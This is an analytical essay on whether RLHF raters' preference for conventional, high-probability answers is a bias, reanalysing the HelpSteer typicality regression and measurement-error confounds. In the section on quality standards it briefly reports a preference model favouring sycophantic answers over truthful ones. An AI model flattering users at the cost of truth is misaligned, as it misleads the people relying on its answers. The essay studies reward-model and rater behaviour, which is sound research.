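# Do Raters Prefer Conventional AI Answers out of Bias or Because They Are Better?

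## What would make a preference for conventional answers a bias?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as base models, which are language models trained only to predict text. Developers then tune the base model on human feedback. People called raters, or annotators, compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the sort of answer the raters chose.

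Raters tend to pick the more conventional of two answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) calls this typicality bias and argues that it is largely responsible for mode collapse, a tuned model's tendency to give nearly the same answer each time even when many answers would be acceptable. The opposing view is that conventional answers win because they are often better, in that they are clearer, more often correct, and closer to what the user asked for. People on either side can accept the same record of choices and still disagree about whether the preference is a bias.

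Suppose someone asks for a joke about coffee, and a rater compares two answers. The stock answer, an example from Zhang and colleagues, is that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. The other answer is fresher and describes cold brew as coffee on a gap year, but the rater picks the stock one.

Suppose someone asks why they get dizzy when they stand up. One answer gives the standard explanation that blood pressure drops briefly on standing, and that dehydration and some medicines make this worse. It adds that a doctor should look into the dizziness if it keeps happening. A rater picks this answer over one that opens with a rare tumour of the adrenal gland.

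Few people would call the medical choice a bias, since the blood-pressure explanation is standard largely because it is usually right. It is less clear that being standard makes a joke better, although a pun may also have become popular because it is funny. The training data records both choices the same way, as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

### From choices to scores

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one the rater chose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers collect these pairs. A rater converses with a model, receives two candidate replies and marks a preference, often on a scale. Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle. An early one from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had eight points and did not allow ties. Developers usually reduce the mark to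 a binary label before training, so a rater who found two jokes about equally funny and slightly preferred the familiar one counts the same as a rater who was sure.

*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, gives several reasons for having raters compare answers instead of scoring each one. Rankings tend to be easier to collect, and people's scores vary a lot because it is hard to reduce a complex answer to one number. Scores may also fail to separate answers of similar quality. But in a comparison, the chosen answer only has to be preferred to the other one in the pair. Both can be wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns against treating the labels as ground truth, since raters work under instructions and time pressure and may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

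Developers turn the pairs into scores by fitting a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B equal to the difference of their scores:

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B)$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. For each pair, the training program computes the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that turns log-odds into a probability, and adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two.

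Nothing in this procedure refers to quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes it as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that the resulting score represents whatever aspects of the answers the raters were using. If familiarity was one of those aspects, the score reflects it too.

Sun and Shen (2024) stress in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to keep the true ranking of answers, so it need not matter if its scores exaggerate or understate the differences in quality between them. But extra weight on familiarity can also change the ranking, by putting a slightly worse, more familiar answer above a better one.

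### Putting a number on "conventional"

To test any of this, researchers need to measure how expected an answer is. The usual measure of this typicality is the answer's average log-probability per token under a base model, a token being a word or part of a word:

$$\text{typicality}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $T$ its number of tokens. A base model suits the purpose because its developers trained it to give high probability to the text in a vast corpus. Zhang and colleagues argue that its probabilities therefore reflect how typical a text is. Averaging matters because each token adds a negative number, so a plain sum would make every long answer look unusual.

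Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it surprise. When they used one base model (Mistral-7B) to score short stories from another (OLMo-2), the average surprise was 1.915 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), which corresponds to a probability of about 15% for the token that came next. They first scored stories without the writing prompt, and a one-word story, "Silence", came out at 6.2 nats per token because any opening is hard to predict without context. Including the prompt before the story fixed this.

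The measure is calculated token by token, so it reflects the wording of an answer as well as its ideas. A base model would assign a low probability to the blood-pressure explanation if it were written in rhyming couplets, but might assign a fairly high one to the answer about the adrenal tumour if it were written in textbook prose. Raters could therefore prefer high-probability answers because they like plain phrasing, even if they have no aversion to unusual ideas.

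Measured typicality also depends on the model used to measure it. Nik Khah and Bahreini used the base and fully tuned versions of OLMo-2 to score the same stories. Stories written by the base model were harder to predict for the tuned version than for the base version, by 0.434 nats per token, and stories written by the tuned model were easier, by 0.581. Measuring with a tuned model would therefore mix ordinary conventionality with chatbot style, which is a good reason to use base models.

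### Three readings of one choice

The rater who picked the mugging joke may have found the pun easy to read because she had seen it before, and mistaken that ease for wit. Zhang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation and support it with psychological research, including work on processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read and understand.

In the medical case, a rater without medical training can't check whether a tumour explains the dizziness, but she knows that the blood-pressure explanation agrees with what she has read elsewhere. Widely repeated explanations are, on the whole, right more often than ones she has never seen. Familiarity is therefore a valid cue for her, meaning that it predicts quality by the standard that matters. Relying on it is sensible, even though she will sometimes be wrong.

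The user may also want a conventional answer. Someone who asks for a cover letter usually wants it to look like a cover letter, so the conventional form is part of the request rather than a sign of some other virtue.

One way to distinguish the reasons for preferring a conventional answer is to imagine telling the rater everything about both answers, including how this user would react to each. If familiarity had misled her, she would change her mind and have reason to regret her earlier choices. If she had used familiarity as a cue to quality, she would no longer need it, but she would have no reason to regret having used it. If the user wants convention for its own sake, her preference would stay the same. A single preference pair doesn't show which reason applied, and the same rater may well choose for all three reasons in one afternoon.

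### Bias as a gap between two weights

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, developed in the mid-twentieth century, provides terms for this problem. It describes how people use cues they can observe to judge something they can't. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with guessing a stranger's age from hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the person's actual age. Cue utilisation is the cue's correlation with the observer's guess, which may or may not match its ecological validity.

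*Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information* makes the same comparison in medicine, between how clinical information relates to a patient's actual state and how it relates to nurses' judgements of risk. The mismatch is extreme when people try to tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text. They take first-person pronouns and references to personal experience as signs of a human author, but these cues have little or no connection to who wrote the text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes such cues as plausible but invalid.

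For model answers, the cue is typicality and the hidden quantity is quality. Simple correlations won't quite do, because typical answers may also be more correct, and typicality would then get credit for correctness. Regression weights are better, since they hold the other measured features fixed. Write $\Delta T$ for the difference in typicality between two answers and $\Delta C$ for the difference in correctness. Then fit two equations to the same pairs:

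$$\text{log-odds that raters choose A} = \alpha\,\Delta T + \beta\,\Delta C$$

$$\text{log-odds that A is better by the standard} = \alpha^{*}\,\Delta T + \beta^{*}\,\Delta C$$

The first equation requires only the raters' choices, while the second requires a separate judgment of each pair of answers, for instance from a physician with time and reference books. The typicality weight $\alpha$ is how much raters' choices depend on typicality when measured quality is held fixed, and $\alpha^{*}$ is how much they should depend on it. Typicality bias is the difference, $\alpha - \alpha^{*}$.

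This definition differs slightly from the one in *Verbalized Sampling*, where the reward is "true task utility" plus $\alpha$ times typicality plus noise, and any positive $\alpha$ is a bias. The two definitions would agree if the analyst could hold all of quality fixed, because typicality would then predict nothing more about quality and $\alpha^{*}$ would be zero. In practice, the analyst holds fixed only what has been measured, which is correctness in that paper's main test, so $\alpha$ includes both the bias and anything else that makes conventional answers better, such as clarity.

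Suppose raters' log-odds of choosing an answer rise by 0.35 for each standard deviation of the typicality gap between paired answers, which is about what Zhang and colleagues estimate from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. Suppose also that the chosen standard justifies a rise of 0.25, a figure invented for this example. The remaining 0.10 is bias. In a thousand pairs with a typicality gap of one standard deviation and no other measured difference, raters would choose the more typical answer about 587 times, and it would be the better answer by that standard about 562 times. Someone who saw only the 587 could conclude that raters are strongly biased toward conventional answers, even though over two thirds of the effect is sound judgement.

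The difference can also be negative, if raters give typicality less weight than they should. It follows that the right weight is often not zero. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes a parallel point about answer length and similar features, each of which may carry some signal about quality. It cites experiments in which weakening the link between length and reward made reward models worse at predicting preferences, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Those experiments tested the models against the annotators' own choices, so they show that length helps predict what annotators prefer, but not whether the annotators were right to prefer it.

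Brunswik objected to experiments in which rats always found food behind a black door and never behind a white one, because the colour of a door doesn't predict anything that perfectly outside the laboratory. How well a cue predicts something depends on the environment. Typicality is an excellent guide to quality when a fluent answer is paired with a garbled one, but it may be almost useless when both answers are polished jokes. So $\alpha^{*}$ has to come from the same mix of prompts and answers as $\alpha$.

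This also suggests how honest, sensible raters could be biased. According to *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, research in Brunswik's tradition assumes that people rely on a cue to the extent that it is predictive. If raters learned how much weight to give odd-sounding text from everyday reading, where it often is a sign of error, that weight may be right in that setting but too high for comparing two fluent answers from a language model.

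### Why noisy ratings call for ratios

Subtracting 0.25 from 0.35 assumes that the two numbers are on the same scale. They may not be. Suppose a rater's sense of how much better A is than B equals $a\,\Delta T + b\,\Delta C$, plus random noise from haste, misreading and mood. If the noise follows the logistic curve and has scale $s$, the log-odds of her choice are

$$\frac{a}{s}\,\Delta T + \frac{b}{s}\,\Delta C$$

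A regression can estimate only the ratios $a/s$ and $b/s$, not $a$ and $b$ separately. If the noise $s$ doubles, both estimated weights halve. The 0.35 becomes 0.175, and an analyst who compared that with 0.25 would conclude that raters neglect typicality, even though their inclinations hadn't changed.

A large fitted weight on typicality does not by itself show bias. A rater might judge without any noise but have only typicality to go on. If the more typical answer is better 56% of the time, her best policy is to choose it every time. Her fitted weight would then be enormous, even though she is making the best possible use of a weak cue.

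The ratio $a/b$ measures how much typicality counts relative to correctness. The noise cancels in this ratio, so it is safer to compare the raters' ratio with the standard's. The table below uses illustrative figures. The standard's weights are 0.25 on typicality and 1.00 on correctness, and the raters' weight on typicality is always 0.35.

| Raters' weight on correctness | Ratio of typicality to correctness | Raters' typicality weight, rescaled so that correctness counts 1.00 | Bias |
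|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The original bias estimate of 0.10 holds only if raters give correctness the same weight as the standard does. If their correctness weight is 0.70, the bias is two and a half times as large. If it is 1.40, there is no bias, and the raters are applying exactly the right trade-off, only more consistently.

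Ratios can also mislead, because they depend on the feature used for comparison. Raters who can't check facts will put too little weight on correctness, which raises the ratio even if they give typicality the right weight. The table therefore measures only whether raters overweight typicality relative to correctness. It would be wise to repeat the comparison with another feature in place of correctness.

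Some kinds of noise don't cancel out. If the correctness scores contain errors, only the correctness weight shrinks, and some of the effect of correctness can be wrongly attributed to typicality. Raters' inconsistency may also follow a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during a session systematically distort the labels, and cites earlier findings that variation between labels often has structure. For example, if tired raters favor whatever sounds familiar, fatigue would raise the typicality weight without changing the others.

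### Better by which standard?

Everything so far depends on $\alpha^{*}$, which depends on what "better" means. Three standards of quality recur. Correctness is whether the claims are true or the solution works. The user's own benefit is whether the answer served the person who asked, and the most convenient proxy is that person's satisfaction. Considered expert judgement is what a qualified person concludes with enough time and the right references.

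The raters' weight of 0.35 on typicality can be too high or too low, depending on the standard used to judge the answers. The justified weights in this example are again invented and apply to some set of everyday health questions. If the standard is correctness, the justified weight is 0.25, so the raters overweight typicality by 0.10. If the standard is user satisfaction, the justified weight is 0.40, because users are happiest with explanations they recognise, and the same raters underweight typicality by 0.05. If the standard is specialists' judgment, the justified weight is only 0.05, because specialists think that stock explanations leave out warning signs, and the same raters overweight typicality by 0.30.

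Jokes are an even harder case. A joke is neither true nor false, so if the standard is correctness, every pair is a tie, typicality deserves no weight, and the entire 0.35 is bias. That standard proves the critics of raters right too easily, because it ignores whether a joke is funny. If the standard is user satisfaction, the rater chose well, since a user who has never heard the mugging joke may laugh at it. A comedy writer who has heard it two hundred times would mark it down as stale, and by that writer's standard typicality would deserve a negative weight.

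The standards also conflict in real data. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preference, and the preference model favoured sycophantic answers over truthful ones. Such answers may score well on satisfaction but fail on correctness.

Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) draws on 26,804 blinded pairwise choices and more than 376,000 ratings by over 736 clinicians, covering answers from 13 language models. The clinicians also scored answers for accuracy and harmlessness on a scale from −2 to +2, so the study can compare the profession's preferences with its own safety scores. It reports that the two are misaligned and calls pairwise preference a poor proxy for clinical safety. An expert's quick choice is therefore an unreliable substitute for considered expert judgement,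 at least on safety.

Judging whether a preference for conventional answers is a bias requires a standard for "better" that comes from outside the preference pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* repeats a warning from development economics that people's choices can't by themselves establish what they ought to have. If "better" just meant "what raters choose", $\alpha^{*}$ would equal $\alpha$ in every dataset, and no rater could be biased.

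## What is the evidence that raters favour conventional answers?

Most of the evidence comes from a regression that Zhang and colleagues ran on HelpSteer, the public set of rated answers that the 0.35 in the earlier examples came from. They released the paper in October 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The paper's appendix adds a wider but cruder check on four other datasets.

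The hypothesis came from psychology. Besides processing fluency, Zhang and colleagues cite the mere-exposure effect (people come to like things they encounter often) and the availability heuristic (people judge things to be more likely when they come to mind easily). They also cite schema congruity theory, which predicts that people accept information less critically when it fits what they already believe. All of these would push raters toward familiar text. But psychologists established them in other settings, so estimating how much they sway paid raters scoring chatbot answers requires data from the ratings themselves.

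### The HelpSteer regression

Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is true usefulness plus weighted typicality plus noise:

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. If the two answers are also equally useful, the Bradley–Terry model leaves only the typicality term:

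$$\text{log-odds that A beats B} = \alpha \left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)\right]$$

Estimating $\alpha$ requires pairs of equally useful answers and a record of which answer won. The HelpSteer dataset can approximate this. *ORBIT* (2026) describes it as 37,120 answers with human ratings from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Zhang and colleagues used correctness as a proxy for true usefulness and helpfulness as a proxy for the reward. From the training portion, they formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and counted the answer with the higher helpfulness rating as the winner.

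The regression infers the preferred answer in each pair from separate helpfulness ratings, not from a direct choice between the two, and does not account for how far apart the ratings are. Pairs with equal ratings have no winner, so the results describe only pairs in which raters saw a difference.

Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, rather than the total that appears in their equation. They calculated it with two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B from Meta and GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. The 95% intervals, about 0.43 to 0.71 and 0.51 to 0.79, both exclude zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard errors allow for related pairs, because one answer can appear in several pairs.

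The agreement between the two base models makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of Llama. But both models scored the same answers, and the ratings were also the same, so the result could still come from a quirk of HelpSteer.

### How large is the effect?

The coefficient $\alpha$ is measured per nat of average log-probability. If one answer leads by one nat, its tokens are about 2.7 times as probable on average as its rival's, and an $\alpha$ of 0.57 multiplies its odds of winning by 1.77. Most of the tied pairs differ by less than one nat. The published odds ratios imply that one standard deviation of the gap is about 0.6 nats. A lead of that size multiplies the odds by 1.42 with Llama as the scorer and by 1.47 with GLM, which gives the more typical answer a 59% or 60% chance of winning.

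Zhang and colleagues also express the result as a gain in win probability. With Llama, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival wins 58.7% of the time, compared with 41.3% for an answer one standard deviation less typical, a gain of 17 percentage points. The same calculation with GLM gives a gain of 19 points.

The figure of 17 to 19 is a difference in percentage points between two situations that lie two standard deviations apart, so it does not mean that raters chose the typical answer 17 to 19% more often. Compared with an evenly matched pair, a lead of one standard deviation in typicality raises an answer's chance of winning by only about nine points. Many pairs have a smaller gap, and if the gaps follow a bell curve, the more typical answer wins about 57% of the tied pairs overall. At a gap of one standard deviation, the more typical answer wins 42 to 47% more often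 than its rival. The 42% comes from win rates of 58.7% and 41.3%.

A second analysis used all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and added that difference to the regression. The table gives both sets of results. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Change in win probability, −1 to +1 standard deviation | Implied standard deviation of the gap |
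|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 tied on correctness | 0.569 (0.073) | 1.42 | 17 points | 0.62 nats |
| GLM-4.5 | 6,874 tied on correctness | 0.649 (0.072) | 1.47 | 19 points | 0.59 nats |
| Llama 3.1 405B | all 28,283 | 0.456 (0.048) | 1.80 | 28 points | 1.29 nats |
| GLM-4.5 | all 28,283 | 0.489 (0.048) | 1.83 | 29 points | 1.24 nats |

Zhang and colleagues call the effects in the full set slightly smaller. That is true of $\alpha$, but the effect per standard deviation is larger because the typicality gaps are about twice as wide. Only a quarter of the pairs are tied on correctness, so the typicality gaps in the rest must have a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 nats. Those pairs may include more garbled or off-topic answers, to which a base model assigns low probability and raters give low scores, but we can't tell from the published figures.

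The 28 and 29 points are therefore no stronger evidence of bias than the 17 and 19. In the full set, the regression subtracts the effect of correctness by assuming that each extra rating point shifts the log-odds by the same amount. The comparison of tied pairs doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is the cleaner test, although two answers with equal correctness ratings may still differ in quality.

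### Four more datasets

For the wider check, Zhang and colleagues took 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability. They call this the typicality bias rate. The rate would be about 50% if typicality and preference were unrelated.

The first dataset, TL;DR, comes from OpenAI and consists of human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. The second, UltraFeedback, has labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. HelpSteer2 is the successor to HelpSteer, again with human ratings, and Skywork Preference mixes labels of different origins. Five base models scored every dataset, with these results in percent:

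| Dataset | Source of labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | people | 54.2 | 56.4 | 52.4 | 54.3 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 60.2 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 56.2 | 59.8 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 60.8 |
| Skywork Preference | mixed | 58.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 61.7 |

All twenty rates are above 50%, but two are below the range given for all of them in the accompanying text, which is 4 to 12 points above chance. On TL;DR, Gemma-3-4B is 2.4 points above chance and Qwen3-4B is 1.6 points above.

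For 2,500 pairs and a true rate near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 2500} = 0.01$, or one percentage point, so a 95% interval extends about two points either way. The interval for Qwen3-4B on TL;DR runs from 49.6% to 53.6%, which is compatible with no association. The lower end of the interval for Gemma-3-4B is just above 50%. The other eighteen rates differ from 50% by well over two points.

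Zhang and colleagues also observe that larger base models tend to show higher rates. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the larger models' rates are at least as high as the smaller models' on every dataset. But the highest rates on HelpSteer2 and Skywork come from Qwen3-4B, one of the two smallest models, so size explains at most part of the variation.

A bigger problem is that this check doesn't control for correctness, because most of the datasets lack separate correctness labels. If raters cared only about correctness, and correct answers tended to be more typical, the rates would still be above 50%. The check can show that the association extends beyond HelpSteer, but not that any of it is independent of correctness.

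Some of these preferences also came from a language model rather than people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, confirms that UltraFeedback used GPT-4 in place of human annotators. It adds that GPT-4 is known to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond similarly. A language model's preference for probable text is not evidence that mere exposure or processing fluency sways people. Zhang and colleagues list the source of each dataset's labels but still describe the combined result as a preference of human annotators.

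That leaves two datasets with purely human labels, HelpSteer2 and TL;DR. Averaged over the five base models, the rate is 58.6% on HelpSteer2 and 53.8% on TL;DR. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer both come from NVIDIA, so HelpSteer2 is not a very independent test of the HelpSteer result. TL;DR is the only human-labelled set in the check from an unrelated source, and it has the weakest association of the four.

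### Has anyone else found the same thing?

The researchers who built TL;DR had measured something very similar five years earlier, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They compared their labelers' choices with several automatic measures of summary quality, including log-probability under a supervised model (a language model further trained to imitate human-written summaries). The study's reward models, which learned directly from human choices, predicted the labelers' preferences better than log-probability or any of the other measures.

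Labelers in the same study agreed with one another 66.9% of the time when they compared summaries of news articles. With that much disagreement, no single feature could be expected to predict human choices almost perfectly. The 53.8% average on TL;DR is therefore less weak than it looks, but it is still far too low to describe a rule that raters follow.

The 2020 study also found a case in which typicality stopped predicting what labelers chose. When both summaries came from models already tuned on human feedback, labelers picked the one with the higher log-probability 50% of the time or less. The study's reward models still predicted their choices 62% of the time, so something other than typicality was guiding them.

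One possible reason is that tuning had made all the summaries fairly predictable, so they differed little in typicality. Agreement with labelers also fell for ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, from about 57% to about 50%. Whatever the reason, an association measured on cruder answers may not carry over to present practice, because developers often collect new comparisons between answers from models they have already tuned. The study also found that using a larger supervised model did not reliably increase agreement, which is another reason for caution about the effect of size.

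*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measures the same thing as the typicality bias rate, but for a different purpose. Its "ranking accuracy" is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. The study computes this for existing pre-trained and fine-tuned models, with and without an adjustment for length, and finds low accuracy on nearly every common preference dataset. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because a rate of 58% would be poor for a model that is supposed to rank answers correctly but would still be a clear tilt toward typical text. The low accuracy does show that typicality leaves much of raters' preference unexplained.

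*One Bias After Another* (2026) studies reward models instead of raters. It correlates the scores that reward models give to 4,800 answers with how probable each answer is under a particular language model, relative to a panel of models. Comparing against a panel removes much of the predictability shared by all the models and leaves what is distinctive about one model's style. The paper therefore tests whether a reward model favours text that resembles a given model's output, not whether people favour conventional text.

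No direct replication or reanalysis of the HelpSteer regression seems to have appeared in the year since its release, though other papers have cited the result. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with identifying a root cause of mode collapse, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, presents it as settled that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. Neither has new data on raters. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, summarise the finding more carefully, as a tendency to favour higher-probability answers even when correctness is matched. They fine-tune models on survey responses and computer code, so their experiments don't test the finding either.

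Some of the stronger wording came from the original team. In an earlier version of the paper, submitted to another conference, Zhang and colleagues called the bias "pervasive across all human preference data". They dropped "all" from the later version but kept "pervasive". In a blog post about the work, Zhang, Yu and colleagues write that annotators "consistently prefer" conventional text to equally valid alternatives. "Consistently" overstates a preference found in about 57% of pairs, and "equally valid" rests on a single correctness rating.

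HelpSteer's raters tended to rate the more typical of two answers as more helpful, even when both had the same correctness rating. In two other human-labelled datasets, people also chose the more typical answer somewhat more often than not, but those comparisons didn't control for correctness. These findings are associations between typicality and preference.

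## Does comparing equally correct answers rule out a difference in quality?

Zhang and colleagues' case for a bias depends on treating two answers with the same correctness rating as equally useful. But raters may care about more than correctness, and a correctness rating is only one person's score on a five-point scale.

### What HelpSteer's raters scored

For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), NVIDIA collected 10,459 prompts, about half from the data-labelling company Scale AI and the rest from templates. One of NVIDIA's own models wrote four answers to each. About 200 raters in the United States, who had completed a training course and a test on 35 sample answers, gave each answer the five ratings from 0 to 4, independently of the other answers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds that each answer had only one rater, so the two answers in a pair may have had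 different raters.

This design avoids a common confound. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that when users write their own prompts and choose between the answers, their goals influence both the prompt and the choice. HelpSteer's raters didn't write the prompts, and Zhang and colleagues compared only answers to the same prompt.

HelpSteer also defines correctness broadly. Its raters judge whether an answer is free of mistakes and covers everything in the instruction. An answer missing a necessary detail can't get a 4, and an irrelevant one gets a 0, so the correctness rating includes completeness and relevance, at least roughly. Raters score coherence, which covers clarity, logical flow and repetition, on a separate scale, but there is no scale for tone.

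Two answers with the same correctness score can still differ in accuracy. In an example from the guidelines, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences, and two of the sample summaries get a 4 for correctness. One keeps to the passage, but the other adds that eye damage comes especially from "prolonged exposure" to artificial sources, a claim that isn't in the passage.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score two answers separately and then compare them directly. Annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The correctness scale is just as coarse, so answers with equal correctness scores may also differ in quality.

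### Could coherence explain the effect?

Coherence is the most obvious candidate for a difference in quality that a correctness rating leaves out. *HelpSteer* measured coherence automatically, using perplexity under a base model. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average surprise per token, so an answer with low perplexity is what Zhang and colleagues call a typical answer. The measure was at least 98.5% accurate on a test that uses shuffled text, but shuffling is a much cruder fault than the ones that separate two fluent answers.

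Raters also mention coherence when they explain their choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used a keyword search to link 49.5% of annotators' written reasons to coherence and 49.4% to correctness.

HelpSteer's own ratings suggest a smaller role. Correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.85, so it alone accounts for about 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this to only 73.0%, so they explain about 1% of what correctness leaves unexplained. A rough calculation from the published odds ratio suggests that typicality explains about 4% of the variation in which answer wins a tied pair. The two percentages describe different samples and outcomes, but they make it doubtful that adding the coherence rating to the regression would remove the whole effect of typicality.

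The coherence ratings may be too unreliable to settle the matter. The *HelpSteer* paper gives no figure for agreement between raters. In the first round of HelpSteer2, which used similar guidelines, agreement was 0.472 for correctness and only 0.169 for coherence, on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If HelpSteer's coherence scores were equally noisy, real coherence could matter a good deal even if the scores predicted almost nothing.

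Even so, the refit would be easy because every answer in the public dataset already has all five ratings, but no one appears to have published it.

In the closest analogue, Nik Khah and Bahreini asked language models, rather than people, which of two stories was more creative and measured how much the choice depended on predictability. For the OLMo-2 base model, a story that was one nat per token more predictable was 9.6 percentage points more likely to be picked. When they controlled for the same model's judgement of which story was better, this effect fell to 2.2 points, and for the three tuned versions it vanished or slightly reversed. Judges from the other model family, Zephyr, tended to prefer less predictable stories, and that preference also shrank. These are point estimates without intervals, and a model's judgement of which story is better may already include a preference for predictable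 prose.

### How rating errors can imitate a bias

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the problem. Ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths both rise on hot days. In the paper's simulated data, the correlation between the two was 0.49. It disappeared after controlling for the recorded temperature, but a correlation of 0.33 remained after controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt. The ratings measured temperature imperfectly, so ice cream sales still provided some information about the heat.

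Typicality could predict raters' choices even between answers with equal correctness ratings, because it may correlate with quality, which the ratings measure imperfectly. As an illustration not taken from any of the papers, suppose that raters' choices depend only on $Q$, how much better answer A really is than answer B, and not on typicality itself. $Q$ has variance 1 across pairs. The recorded difference in correctness is $C = Q + e$, where $e$ is random error with variance $s^2$. The difference in typicality, $T$, also has variance 1 and has a correlation of $\rho$ with $Q$.

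The regression predicts $Q$ from $T$ and $C$. Its weights $w_T$ and $w_C$ have to satisfy two equations:

$$w_T + \rho\, w_C = \rho \qquad\qquad \rho\, w_T + (1+s^2)\, w_C = 1$$

Solving them gives

$$w_T = \frac{\rho s^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}$$

With $\rho = 0.4$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, typicality gets a weight of $0.20/1.34 = 0.15$, although it has no effect on anyone's choice. Correctness gets a weight of 0.63 instead of 1. If the rating had no error, or if typicality were uncorrelated with quality, the weight on typicality would be zero.

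Restricting the analysis to ties doesn't help. When two answers of unequal quality get the same rating, rating error must have cancelled out the difference, and the more typical answer is more likely to be the underrated one. If the variables follow bell curves, the covariance of $T$ and $Q$ among tied pairs is $\rho s^2/(1+s^2)$, which is 0.133 in the example. The variance of $T$ is $1-\rho^2/(1+s^2)$, or 0.893. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives 0.15 again.

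The tied and adjusted regressions therefore share this flaw, so the positive $\alpha$ in both is not evidence against it. The agreement between Llama and GLM is not evidence against it either, because the ratings were the same for both.

A tiny p-value doesn't rule out a difference in quality either. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a regression would wrongly find an independent effect when the measures had a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 60% of their variance was measurement error. With 300 observations and correlations of 0.4, it happened 19% of the time. With 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2, it happened 76% of the time. More data makes the p-value smaller even when the effect comes from measurement error.

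### Does likelihood vary with quality in HelpSteer?

Rating error can create this false effect only if typicality correlates with quality. *When are likely answers right?* finds that more probable answers are often more correct, though this depends on the task, the model and the method of generating text. No one seems to have measured the correlation in HelpSteer using an outside standard of quality.

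The gaps in average log-probability are about twice as wide over all pairs as over tied pairs. This hints that less probable answers also tend to be worse, because choosing pairs of similar quality would then narrow the gaps in probability.

But the narrowing is too large for the simple bell-curve model. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $s^2 = 0.5$, restricting to ties should reduce the standard deviation of the gaps by only about 5%. Halving it would take a correlation of nearly 0.9 between typicality and the correctness rating, which is hard to believe. A few garbled answers could produce the narrowing even if typicality and correctness were not strongly related among the ordinary answers.

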